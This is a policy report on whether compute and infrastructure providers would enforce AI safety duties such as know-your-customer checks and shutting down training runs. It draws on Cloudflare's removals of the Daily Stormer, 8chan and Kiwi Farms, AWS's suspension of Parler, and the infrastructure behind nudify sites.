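# Will cloud and infrastructure providers enforce AI safety obligations or resist them?

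## What compute providers do and what AI safety rules could ask of them

Compute providers rent out the processors that AI developers use to train and run their models. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Training one of the most capable models can take tens of thousands of these chips for months, and many developers rent them because building a data centre costs so much. Several proposals for AI safety rules would therefore have compute providers check who their customers are, report very large training runs and cut off customers who break the rules.

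Governments have imposed few AI safety duties on compute providers, so there is little direct evidence of how the companies would respond. There is much more evidence about infrastructure providers more broadly, meaning any company that carries, hosts or protects other people's online services. Courts, regulators and campaigners have pressed these companies for years to block websites or to identify or disconnect customers. Some companies acted before anyone could compel them, while others went to court or threatened to leave the country.

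### The layers between a developer and a user

An AI model reaches its users through a stack of services, most of which the user never notices.

| Layer | What it does | Who runs it (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Perform the calculations of training and running models | Nvidia, Google and Huawei design them |
| Data centre | Houses, powers, cools and connects the chips | Cloud companies, SpaceX, Huawei |
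| Cloud | Rents out processing, storage and networking | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, CoreWeave |
| Hosted model | Runs a finished model and answers requests | OpenAI, Anthropic, the cloud companies' own model services |
| Content delivery | Keeps copies of web pages near users and absorbs attacks on sites | Cloudflare, Akamai |
| Name lookup | Turns a website's name into the numerical address a computer needs (the service is a DNS resolver) | Internet access companies, Google, Cloudflare |
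| Internet access | Carries traffic to homes and offices | Comcast, Cox |

The same company often works at several layers. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents them out, trains its own Gemini models and runs a public DNS resolver. But what a company can stop depends on the layer. If a DNS resolver no longer answers for a website's name, the site keeps running, and visitors can reach it by switching to another resolver. If a content delivery company drops the site, the owner has to find a replacement or go without protection against attacks. If a cloud company closes an account, it stops the computation itself.

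AI safety proposals mostly concern the cloud layer, and within it infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and choose what software to run on it. Customers are hard to supervise under this arrangement because the provider may know only that its machines are in use, whereas a company that hosts a finished model knows which model it is running.

### The proposal to make compute providers intermediaries

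*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government give compute providers a duty modelled on the "know your customer" (KYC) rules in banking. Those rules require a bank to establish who a client is, who ultimately owns the client company and whether its transactions look suspicious. The compute providers' duty would apply to customers whose use of computing power passes a set threshold.

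Egan and Heim were partly trying to close a gap in export controls, the rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud (the 2026 US rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies addresses the same problem). Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would make American companies lose market share while China built up its own supply. They preferred supervised access because a provider can measure a customer's cloud use and end it at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

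The threshold counts operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication or an addition. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the number used to train models like GPT-4. In 2023, that would have covered only a handful of models, all from developers that could afford to comply. The number of models is growing, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25 operations, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. That is still far fewer than the number of customers a bank has to check.

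*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the proposal. It compares compute providers with airlines, which, on the government's behalf, keep passenger records, check identities and deny some passengers boarding. Compute providers would have four roles in AI regulation: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by limiting or ending access.

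AI safety rules could require providers to protect their customers' model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Providers already guard their buildings, run firewalls and isolate customers from one another. Heim and colleagues judge these measures adequate against most opportunistic attackers but inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. The new duty would be to meet a higher security standard, and it would apply to any provider able to host the training of a frontier model, meaning a model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

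Record keeping is easier. A provider would keep records of how many chips each customer used and for how long, so that after an accident a regulator could find out who trained the model responsible. Providers already have nearly all of this information because they need it for billing, and keeping it requires no judgement about the customer.

Verification requires judgement. Suppose developers must notify the government before training a model above the threshold, and one tells its provider that it is training several small models instead. The provider would compare that claim with the computing the developer actually used and flag a mismatch for investigation.

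As an enforcer, a provider could withhold a large cluster of chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It could also slow, suspend or close the account of a customer that breaks the rules. Cloud companies already close accounts under their acceptable-use policies, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses, and Heim and colleagues call this kind of enforcement highly feasible. But in 2024 a provider had to look at a customer's code or data to disable one dangerous model without disrupting the customer's other work.

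American law has never imposed a full set of AI safety obligations on compute providers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It also contributed to the US proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers. Neither the order nor the proposal required a provider to halt a training run merely because the resulting model might be dangerous. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

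Later proposals go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all access, tie it to verified identities and deny computing above a threshold to anyone unverified. In the US Congress, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency such as a loss of control, and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers in its lame-duck session at the end of the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill is aimed at AI companies, and a federal cybersecurity agency would decide which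 ones it covers. But if a developer could not or would not shut down its own model, the company hosting it would be the obvious next recipient of the order.

### What a provider can and cannot see

When a customer signs up, the provider collects names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which the customer connects. A determined customer can fake much of this. Billing data are far harder to fake, because the provider produces them itself. It knows which chips the customer reserved, how many, how the network connects them, and for how many hours the customer had them. From these figures it can estimate the computing involved:

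operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

The estimate is a ceiling for any single job, since the customer may have divided the time among many.

Providers also monitor the health of their machines, and the readings partly reveal what the machines are doing. Large training runs tend to keep the chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns and have little contact with the outside internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and found that companies often already collect such measurements to tune their services.

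Software can recognise AI training from basic hardware measurements such as power draw, temperature and utilisation. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took such measurements once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the customer's code or data. However, the largest machines in the test had eight chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands of times as many. Heim and colleagues also warned that an earlier classifier's 5% error rate might be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

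Cloud providers mostly cannot see what their customers are computing or why. They promise not to look at a customer's code or data without permission, unless the law compels them or they need to do so to keep the machines running. Some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware blocks the provider's access. A provider therefore does not normally know what data a model was trained on, what the model can do, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. Egan and Heim propose that customers declare what they want the computing for, but concede that a provider would find the declaration difficult to verify. Confidential computing might one day help by letting a customer prove a single fact, such as that it ran a particular test, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated this method in commercial use.

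*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) is sceptical of any supervision of the cloud. It cites the objection that customer checks conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. Heim and colleagues reply to the privacy objection that their scheme targets only a few large corporations, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. That seems a fair answer for large training runs. A scheme this narrow does less to address the misuse of finished models, because someone using a model to look for weaknesses in other people's software may not use enough computing to stand out.

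### One training run, from sign-up to cut-off

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model with 10^26 operations on rented machines. Heim and colleagues estimate that this would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading chip when they wrote, for 90 days.

When a start-up opens an account, the provider learns its name, address and payment method. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would also ask for proof of incorporation, a list of directors, a statement of purpose, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check the answers against government registers, though a well-made shell company might still pass.

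A provider can learn more from a customer's order for chips than from the paperwork. Renting 60,000 chips for 90 days uses about 130 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $250 million even at two dollars an hour. Customers negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, usually well in advance, because chips are scarce. The provider therefore knows before the first machine starts work that the customer could pass the threshold. The size of the cluster and the fast links between the chips also suggest that the customer plans to train a large model. If the provider is going to insist on a government notification, it is easiest to do so before the work begins.

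Once training begins, the provider can check the machines' behaviour against the stated purpose. Serving a finished model to the public should generate plenty of internet traffic, and this customer has little. The provider can therefore be fairly confident that it is hosting a training run, though it cannot tell whether the model is learning chemistry or customer service. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, which here would come on about day 45 and day 72. They would also have the provider terminate the start-up's access if it reached the threshold without having passed the identity check.

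The start-up might try to avoid all this by splitting the run among several providers, so that each sees only a smaller customer, much as money launderers split a large deposit to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Software that recognises training is also less accurate when the work is distributed this way, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that splitting a run was impractical. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times the computing of the last, so with a threshold just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers, each with a large spare cluster. There is much more capacity now. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates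 that the leading developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing, which leaves a great deal for others. An order that would have stood out in 2024 may look ordinary by the end of 2026, unless regulators revise the threshold or providers share information about their customers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share this information, but recognised that US competition law might be an obstacle.

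Suppose that on day 80 a regulator discovers that the start-up never filed the required notice, and orders the provider to stop the run. The provider can do this with existing technology by revoking the account's access, which halts the training. Because it meters traffic, it can also tell whether a large amount of data left the cluster beforehand, but not whether that data included a copy of the unfinished model. If the start-up did take a copy, it can resume the work elsewhere.

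### Ability and willingness

The provider in this example could have stopped the run at any time after the order came in. But it would have lost a customer worth a quarter of a billion dollars, and it might have been sued if the regulator turned out to be wrong. Other customers might also have begun to wonder how safe their own contracts were. Technical studies of what a provider can detect do not show how a company would weigh these consequences.

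Banking, the model for the scheme, had this problem. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks obeyed them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry. The banks had probably been able to report all along and started doing so because they feared penalties.

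Some compute providers have shown more enthusiasm than the banks did. Microsoft publicly called for KYC checks on users of powerful AI computing in 2023, before any law required them. Egan and Heim think a regulator could build on this goodwill, but they warn that the government would need outside expertise to keep the industry from steering its own regulator. Large companies may also object less to a new duty because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones can.

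The neutrality norm pulls the other way. Under this norm, infrastructure providers should serve all lawful customers without judging content or purpose. Companies do not follow it consistently. Heim and colleagues point out that Microsoft proposed in 2017 that big technology companies should act as a "Digital Switzerland" and take no government's side in cyberattacks. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Microsoft was defending the Ukrainian government's networks.

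A company also has a reason to disconnect suspect customers if it fears contributory liability, which is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging another person's wrong. Cox v. Sony concerned this kind of liability for providers. A safe harbour protects a company from liability for what its customers do, often on condition that it takes specified steps, which gives it a reason to take them.

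Many compute providers also develop AI models or invest in the companies that do, whereas most internet companies have no such interest in the sites they carry. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both have ties to Anthropic. Where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections and perhaps limits on such partnerships.

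An inspector would not have to rely entirely on the company's own figures. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of measurement, they could tell with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, without help from the chip's operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that coarser power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, for example, a climate simulation. The inspector would also need access to the building, and the experiment measured only one chip rather than a whole data centre.

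### How providers respond to demands

A provider that comes under pressure to identify, block or disconnect someone can respond in six main ways:

- It acts unasked. It limits or ends a service although no law or order requires this, usually under its acceptable-use policy. There may be loud public pressure all the same.
- It complies, doing in full what the rule or order requires.
- It complies narrowly, doing the least that the wording allows, for instance by blocking a site in one country and leaving it available everywhere else.
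- It lobbies or litigates, trying to change the rule or have a court strike it down.
- It refuses. It stays in the country and does not obey.
- It leaves, withdrawing servers, services or investment from the country. An exit threat is a statement that it will do so rather than obey, and the company may or may not carry it out.

A company can do several of these at once, for example by obeying an order while appealing it. The terms describe only conduct, so they apply equally to a company that complies because it agrees with a rule and one that complies because it fears a fine. The second company may stop complying if it no longer faces fines.

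Some of the best evidence comes from blocking orders, in which a court or regulator orders a provider to stop traffic to, or name lookup for, a given site or address. The analogy to compute is imperfect because outsiders can check blocking more easily than they can check training runs. Anyone who suspects a provider of ignoring an order can try to load the site, and if the provider blocks the wrong site, its owner and visitors are likely to notice. A provider that dislikes a blocking order therefore has to defy it more or less openly or fight it in court. But often only the customer and the provider know that a training run exists, so a provider that disliked a duty to report training runs could look for them less carefully, and outsiders might not find out for years.

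Cutting off a frontier developer also costs a provider far more than blocking a website does. The developer may be among its cloud host's biggest customers, while a company that receives a blocking order may have no contract with the site, as is usual for the operator of a DNS resolver. Losing service also harms the developer more, because a developer that loses 60,000 chips in the middle of a training run will struggle to replace them, whereas a small website can often find another host within days.

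## Cloudflare's removal of the Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and protects them from attack, has stopped serving three notorious sites: the Daily Stormer in 2017, 8chan in 2019 and Kiwi Farms in 2022. No law or court required it to. Its executives publicly explained each decision, and each time they also argued that a company like theirs should not normally make such decisions.

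### The neutrality norm and its critics

Their reluctance comes from the neutrality norm, which derives partly from the law of common carriage. English and American law long ago required ferrymen, and later railways and telephone companies, to serve anyone who paid, on the same terms. A telephone company cannot refuse a line to a racist, and it is generally not liable for what callers say. Hosting and content delivery companies mostly have no such duty to serve, so their neutrality is a policy they can abandon.

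The other root is the internet's end-to-end design, in which the network only moves packets of data and the computers at either end do the rest, such as interpreting what arrives. The network can deliver a packet without checking whether it contains part of an email or a film. On this view, responsibility for content also belongs at the ends, with the people who can see it. Cloudflare fits this design less well than a cable company does, because it inspects traffic to filter out attacks and keeps copies of its customers' pages.

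In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* (2017), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, bases the case for neutrality mainly on due process. He argues that people who use a system should be able to know its rules in advance, and that decisions should be public and not arbitrary. He thinks that courts and legislators have the legitimacy to restrict content on these terms and that companies do not.

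A host can delete a single image, but a company that only protects a site from attack must either expose the whole site or leave it alone. In *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* (2022), Cloudflare executive Alissa Starzak argues that, to limit collateral damage, complaints should go to whoever can act most narrowly, usually the site's owner or host.

Supporters of the norm also fear that a provider that removes one customer will then censor others on demand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in 2017 that any tactic used to silence neo-Nazis would soon be used against others. Fortune (2017) reported that the group worried most about domain registrars and security services, because they often have few competitors. Some evidence supports the fear of censorship on demand. Prince and Starzak, in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* (2022),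 report that after the first two removals many more authoritarian governments tried to have Cloudflare drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification back to it. The two name no governments and give no figures.

Critics answer that a neutral provider still keeps harmful customers online. *Keeping the Lights On*, by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, accuses Cloudflare of providing critical services to sites that promote terrorism and violent extremism. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and cybercrime, complained in 2024 that many sellers of "bulletproof" hosting, which ignores abuse reports, themselves relied on Cloudflare's name servers. It also found that every domain it observed on those servers from one registrar was linked to phishing.

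Cloudflare used to argue that dropping a site would only make it slower and easier to attack. In 2017 Prince conceded that this was becoming less true, because attackers could now send so much traffic that a site with enemies could hardly stay up without a network like Cloudflare's. If so, a neutral security company may be the main thing keeping a hated site online.

### Three removals and their reasons

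In 2013, a technology magazine asked why Cloudflare protected a site that the magazine associated with terrorism. Cloudflare (2013) replied that a website is speech and "not a bomb", and that it would be "creepy" to monitor what passed through its network. It said it would obey a valid court order but had never received one about this site. Prince said he would not change his mind even if a site harmed his family. He gave the example of a hacker who had broken into his email and published details of the attack on a site that used Cloudflare. The company had kept the hacker as a customer.

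Four years later Prince made an exception. On 16 August 2017, Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, a few days after a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, ended in a killing. Prince said the tipping point was a claim by the site's operators that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. In an email to his staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he called the people behind the site "assholes" and said "I'd had enough". Fortune reported that in the same email he called the decision arbitrary and acknowledged that he had too much power over what could appear online.

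Cloudflare's terms let it drop any customer at its sole discretion, so Prince did not need to identify a breach. The site had begun to embarrass Cloudflare, and nothing in his explanation suggests that its content had become worse. Prince warned in the same post that the decision was dangerous. Some of the first demands to drop the site had come from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could knock the site offline. Since 2013 the company had stated in its transparency reports that it had never removed a customer because of political pressure, and Prince expected a long internal debate about whether it could keep saying so.

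Cloudflare returned to its old position for a time. In February 2019 its employee Justin Paine, in *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds*, wrote that the company should provide its services "in a content-neutral way". That August a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a manifesto on 8chan, a forum with almost no moderation. Cloudflare stopped serving 8chan within days.

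This time Cloudflare's reason looked more like a rule. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan* (2019), Prince wrote that Cloudflare tolerated reprehensible content but not platforms that directly inspire tragedies and are "lawless by design". He admitted that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. But the rule does not explain the timing. Prince noted that the gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the suspect in a synagogue shooting in Poway, California, had also used 8chan. Those attacks took place in March and April 2019, and Cloudflare kept protecting the forum for months afterwards.

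Prince acknowledged that removing 8chan would achieve little. The Daily Stormer had quickly come back online through a competitor that advertised that it disregarded legal process, and the site's operators boasted of having more readers than ever. He expected 8chan to do the same. He wrote that dropping it "takes heat off of us" but does nothing about why people turn to such sites.

By August 2022, Cloudflare had decided that both removals were mistakes. Its users then included Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for stalking and harassment. Clara Sorrenti, a transgender Twitch streamer, had started a campaign for Cloudflare to drop the forum. On 31 August, Prince and Starzak published a long defence of the company's policy without naming Kiwi Farms. They compared withdrawing protection from a site because of its content to a fire brigade refusing to put out fires in the homes of immoral people.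 They also wrote that, after talking to policymakers, the company had concluded that it should not have the power to do this. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a fire brigade does not help the householder harm anyone, whereas Cloudflare was keeping online a forum whose users were harassing people.

Three days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. Visitors who came through its network now saw a notice and a link to an explanation. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) attributes the reversal to threats on the forum, which had worsened so much in 48 hours that the company saw an "immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare had been reporting threats to police in several countries for two weeks, but it thought the danger was growing faster than the police could act.

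Cloudflare denied acting directly because of the campaign. But by its own account the campaign played some part, because the forum's users felt attacked and became more aggressive as the pressure grew. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2022) described the decision as an about-face following the online campaign. Both explanations can be true, since Cloudflare may have sincerely believed that someone was about to die, and may have been watching the forum so closely because of the campaign.

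Cloudflare asked others not to treat its block of Kiwi Farms as a precedent, and said it should have waited for legal process with the Daily Stormer and 8chan. But in December 2022 Starzak wrote that all three sites had inspired physical harm that neither the police nor better-placed companies had dealt with. This is hard to reconcile with Prince's 2017 explanation of the Daily Stormer removal, which gave the operators' claim about Cloudflare as the tipping point and did not mention physical harm. In August 2022 he and Starzak had given another reason, that the company found the site's content reprehensible. A customer reading Cloudflare's posts in 2017 could not have predicted which site it would remove next.

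### Hosting, security and name lookup

Cloudflare has been more consistent about what it will withdraw. Prince and Starzak divide its services into hosting, security services and core internet services, and accept the most responsibility for hosting.

| Service | Effect of withdrawing it | When Cloudflare says it will restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The content goes offline until someone publishes it elsewhere | When it believes content is illegal, harmful or violates other people's rights |
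| Security and content delivery | The site stays up but attackers can reach it | When the customer is under sanctions, the content is illegal in the United States, or a legal order requires it (usually only in the country concerned) |
| Core services, including DNS | The restriction takes effect worldwide | After a legal order, which it will generally challenge or appeal |

When Cloudflare protects a site without hosting it, it generally passes requests to remove content to the hosting company, according to its transparency report for the second half of 2025. If the host ignores the request, as sellers of bulletproof hosting promise to, the content stays online and Cloudflare continues to protect the site.

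Cloudflare's reasons are partly self-interested. Prince and Starzak write that each time the company uses its own discretion over security or core services, it weakens its court arguments against orders to block content worldwide. Those arguments also matter in its dispute with Italy over blocking orders. Neutrality also saves money. Most of Cloudflare's millions of customers pay nothing, and the company receives thousands of demands a day to drop someone for offensive content, so examining each demand would be expensive and bring in no revenue.

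Cloudflare responds more to the threat of prosecution than to complaints. In 2018 the United States made it a crime to provide online services that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Starzak calls the law "profoundly misguided", but the company withdrew all its services from a few sites to avoid criminal liability.

A compute provider is a host in this scheme. Withdrawing its machines stops the customer's work directly, without relying on an attacker to take the customer offline, so Cloudflare's main objection to dropping customers does not apply. Its concern about collateral damage still applies. Prince and Starzak say that Cloudflare would not automatically cut off a shopping platform with millions of customers because one of them had broken the rules. A cloud company could make the same argument about an AI developer with millions of users, particularly if it cannot disable one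 dangerous model without closing the whole account.

### Amazon's suspension of Parler

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, fully hosted Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, until it suspended the service in January 2021. Parler reported 15 million accounts and moderated posts only after they appeared. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that AWS told Parler several times that its users' posts violated the acceptable-use policy. AWS suspended Parler within days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January.

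Parler sued AWS, accusing it of breaking competition law, breaching their contract and wrongfully interfering with its business. It alleged that AWS had acted from political motives to favour Twitter. Parler did not deny that users had posted material that broke the policy, but said it was working on the problem. It also argued that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but another clause let AWS immediately suspend a customer in breach.

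On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to reinstate Parler while the case continued. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured "obligating AWS to host the kind of abusive, violent content at issue" (Legal IT Insider, *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*, 2021). Parler was then running a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, *Parler loses early legal battle*, 2021). Parler also complained that AWS had made it toxic to other hosts.

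The ruling was preliminary and came from a single district court. Amazon had also argued that Section 230, the US law that shields online services from many lawsuits over content, might protect it from competition claims. The judge did not rule on that question, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* (2021). Still, the case suggests that an American cloud company can drop a customer quickly if its contract prohibits what the customer did and the customer cannot deny doing it.

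For AI safety, much would then depend on how the provider words its contract. Training a dangerous model may be legal, so a policy that prohibits only unlawful or abusive uses might not cover it. A provider that wanted the power to stop such a run could write it into its terms before renting out the chips. But a provider may not use a power it has. AWS had already identified violations on Parler before the riot, but suspended the network only afterwards.

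### AI "nudify" sites

Nudify sites use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, usually without their consent. They are a useful test of the neutrality norm because the harm is serious and well known but rarely amounts to a single national emergency. In July 2025, the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos and Indicator, a publication about online deception, reviewed 85 of these sites by hand and inspected their source code.

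Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, or 73%. Users could sign in with a Google account on 53 sites. Some sites also took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, directly or through an intermediary. The figure of 62 combines hosting with content delivery, so it does not show how many sites Cloudflare would have put under its stricter hosting policy. Amazon cannot rely on the distinction between hosting and content delivery for any site that ran on Amazon's machines.

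Indicator later found that ten leading sites had received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Traffic to one of the best known, Clothoff, had more than doubled. Five of the ten used Cloudflare and six accepted Google logins, so some of the largest sites could still get mainstream services months after the first survey. Because these were among the most popular sites, it is unclear from this sample whether Amazon, Cloudflare or Google had dropped many of the original 85.

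MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing fake sexual videos, shut down for good in 2025. Its farewell notice blamed a service provider that had permanently withdrawn. If the notice was accurate, a single provider could shut down a major site. The public never learned which company it was or why it withdrew.

Researchers at Dartmouth College and Lancaster University studied the sites that publish fake sexual images of people who had not consented, rather than the tools that make them. They started with 400 web addresses in early 2026 and narrowed them to 88 sites that were actively hosting such images, according to Cole (2026) in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*. Cloudflare provided "the lion's share of services", including hosting, content delivery and name lookup. Google provided security certificates and advertising space to most of the sites.

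Google replied that it could not investigate without the sites' names, and that it bans advertising on this kind of content. WordPress, whose software many of the sites used, said it does not host sites that run its free software or control what they publish. Hany Farid, one of the researchers, answered that WordPress.com, a commercial service with the same leadership, does host millions of sites. Cloudflare did not respond to Cole's request for comment.

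Cloudflare's silence is awkward because its usual argument, that lawmakers should decide what stays online, does not fit these sites well. Publishing AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent is now a federal crime in the United States, and Prince and Starzak wrote in 2022 that Cloudflare withdraws even its security services from content that is illegal there. A provider may not know whether the person in an image consented, but that is a weak excuse for a site devoted to fake sexual images of famous women.

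The law is less clear about the tools, since the person who breaks it may be the user who makes and publishes an image. In February 2026 a group of child-protection organisations was still calling for an explicit worldwide ban on nudify tools, according to IWF's *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026). *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on online harms, found that the sites depend on highly concentrated infrastructure. Clusters of connected operators often run several sites, with shared hosting and legal arrangements that help them evade enforcement. A few providers could therefore disrupt many sites, though the operators are experienced at moving them.

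In 2026, prosecutors also took websites offline. The US Justice Department seized sites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, the Manhattan district attorney seized another 12 sites, which had videos depicting about 1,200 people (Bradbury, *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, 2026).

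### Principle, publicity or emergency

Publicity explains the timing of the voluntary removals better than principle does, since providers acting on principle would treat similar customers alike. Cloudflare gave a new reason each time, and it kept protecting 8chan after two attacks before dropping it after a third. Amazon acted on its contract with Parler only when Parler was national news. Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit in 2025 also followed press reports. But publicity is not enough by itself. Journalists have repeatedly named Amazon, Cloudflare and Google in connection with nudify sites, and many of those sites still use the companies' services. Providers dropped 8chan, Parler and Kiwi Farms when recent or threatened violence had made the provider's own role a news story. Cloudflare also dropped the Daily Stormer in the days after a killing, though Prince gave a different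 reason.

These cases may exaggerate the importance of publicity, since outsiders don't hear about customers a company drops quietly. This is less of a problem with Cloudflare, because Starzak listed only three voluntary removals of this kind up to the end of 2022 and wrote that the company had never taken the easy option of making a difficult decision quietly.

A customer who rents thousands of chips to train a model for breaking into computer systems would have no victims yet, and there would be no posts for campaigners to share. A provider that responds mainly to publicity would leave this customer alone until after an attack, when the customer might already have copied the model elsewhere. Cutting off the account would then protect the provider's reputation but do little to contain the model, much as dropping 8chan eased public pressure on Cloudflare without closing the forum. Kiwi Farms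 also eventually recovered, and it stayed online during a major Cloudflare outage in November 2025 (Yen, 2025, *Cutting a Hydra's Head*).

A provider that acts in emergencies might do better, but only if it can recognise one. The threats on Kiwi Farms were in plain language on a public forum. A compute provider could not detect the danger in the same way by inspecting its own machines. The best evidence would probably be in the developer's safety tests, so someone at the developer, or a regulator, would have to tell the provider.

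A principled provider might not cut the customer off either. One that aimed to prevent serious harm would need contract terms covering dangerous models and a way to check what customers were doing. A provider committed to neutrality would wait for a legal order, and most countries might have no law that allows anyone to issue one.

In 2022 Cloudflare asked for such a law, or at least for a way that providers and the authorities could act together quickly when lives are at risk. It was willing to report threats to the police before it was ready to block Kiwi Farms, and it had worked with law enforcement on potentially violent sites since the Daily Stormer affair. A compute provider with similar views might report a suspicious customer long before it would disconnect one, provided an authority could judge the report and order the machines shut down.

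## What happened to Kiwi Farms afterwards, and hosts that sell refusal

When a provider drops a harmful customer, the customer may simply move to a competitor. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms is a well-documented test of this. Cloudflare and many other companies withdrew from it in the autumn of 2022, when University of Cambridge researchers had already been copying its public posts for years. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, call the campaign probably the industry's most extensive effort of its kind.

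### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

Companies had refused to serve the forum before 2022. Google's advertising service, Mastercard, Visa and PayPal banned it in 2016, and hundreds of companies that rent out small servers did so between 2014 and 2019. Its domain registrar dropped it in 2021, after a software developer whom its users had harassed killed himself, but gave it 14 days to find another registrar. Vu and colleagues found that none of this reduced the forum's overall activity. In 2022 more companies acted against it, most of them within two months.

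| Date in 2022 | Who acted | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 August | Internet access companies discarded its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Stayed online at a Russian web address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare | Lost the Russian address, and activity fell sharply |
| 15 September | DiamWall, another protection company, and the provider of one of its domains | Offline from 19 to 26 September |
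| From 23 October | Zayo, Lumen, Arelion, GTT and other network companies, intermittently | Offline until 29 October |

Zayo, Lumen, Arelion and GTT are four of only about 15 "Tier 1" networks, the largest carriers of internet traffic.

To measure the effect, the researchers used all 10.1 million public posts that about 59,000 users made on the forum from January 2013 to the end of 2022. They also collected half a million messages from its Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from a rival forum, Lolcow Farm, and 11,000 tweets from the campaign. They relied on estimates from Similarweb, an analytics company, for visits to the forum's six web addresses. They checked Similarweb's method against 19 million records of traffic to their own machines and found that it undercounted visits but followed the trends well.

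Cloudflare's withdrawal did little by itself. Posting fell by about 20%, but the publicity increased visits by at least half for a few days and searches for the forum's name sevenfold. Activity collapsed only after DDoS-Guard also withdrew. The forum first came back on 27 September, 24 days after Cloudflare's block, and returned more stably on 30 October. It was completely offline for about 15 days in those eight weeks.

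By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits had settled at about half their earlier level. The missing users had not moved to Lolcow Farm in any significant number. Many people had used Telegram while the forum was offline, but they returned once it was back.

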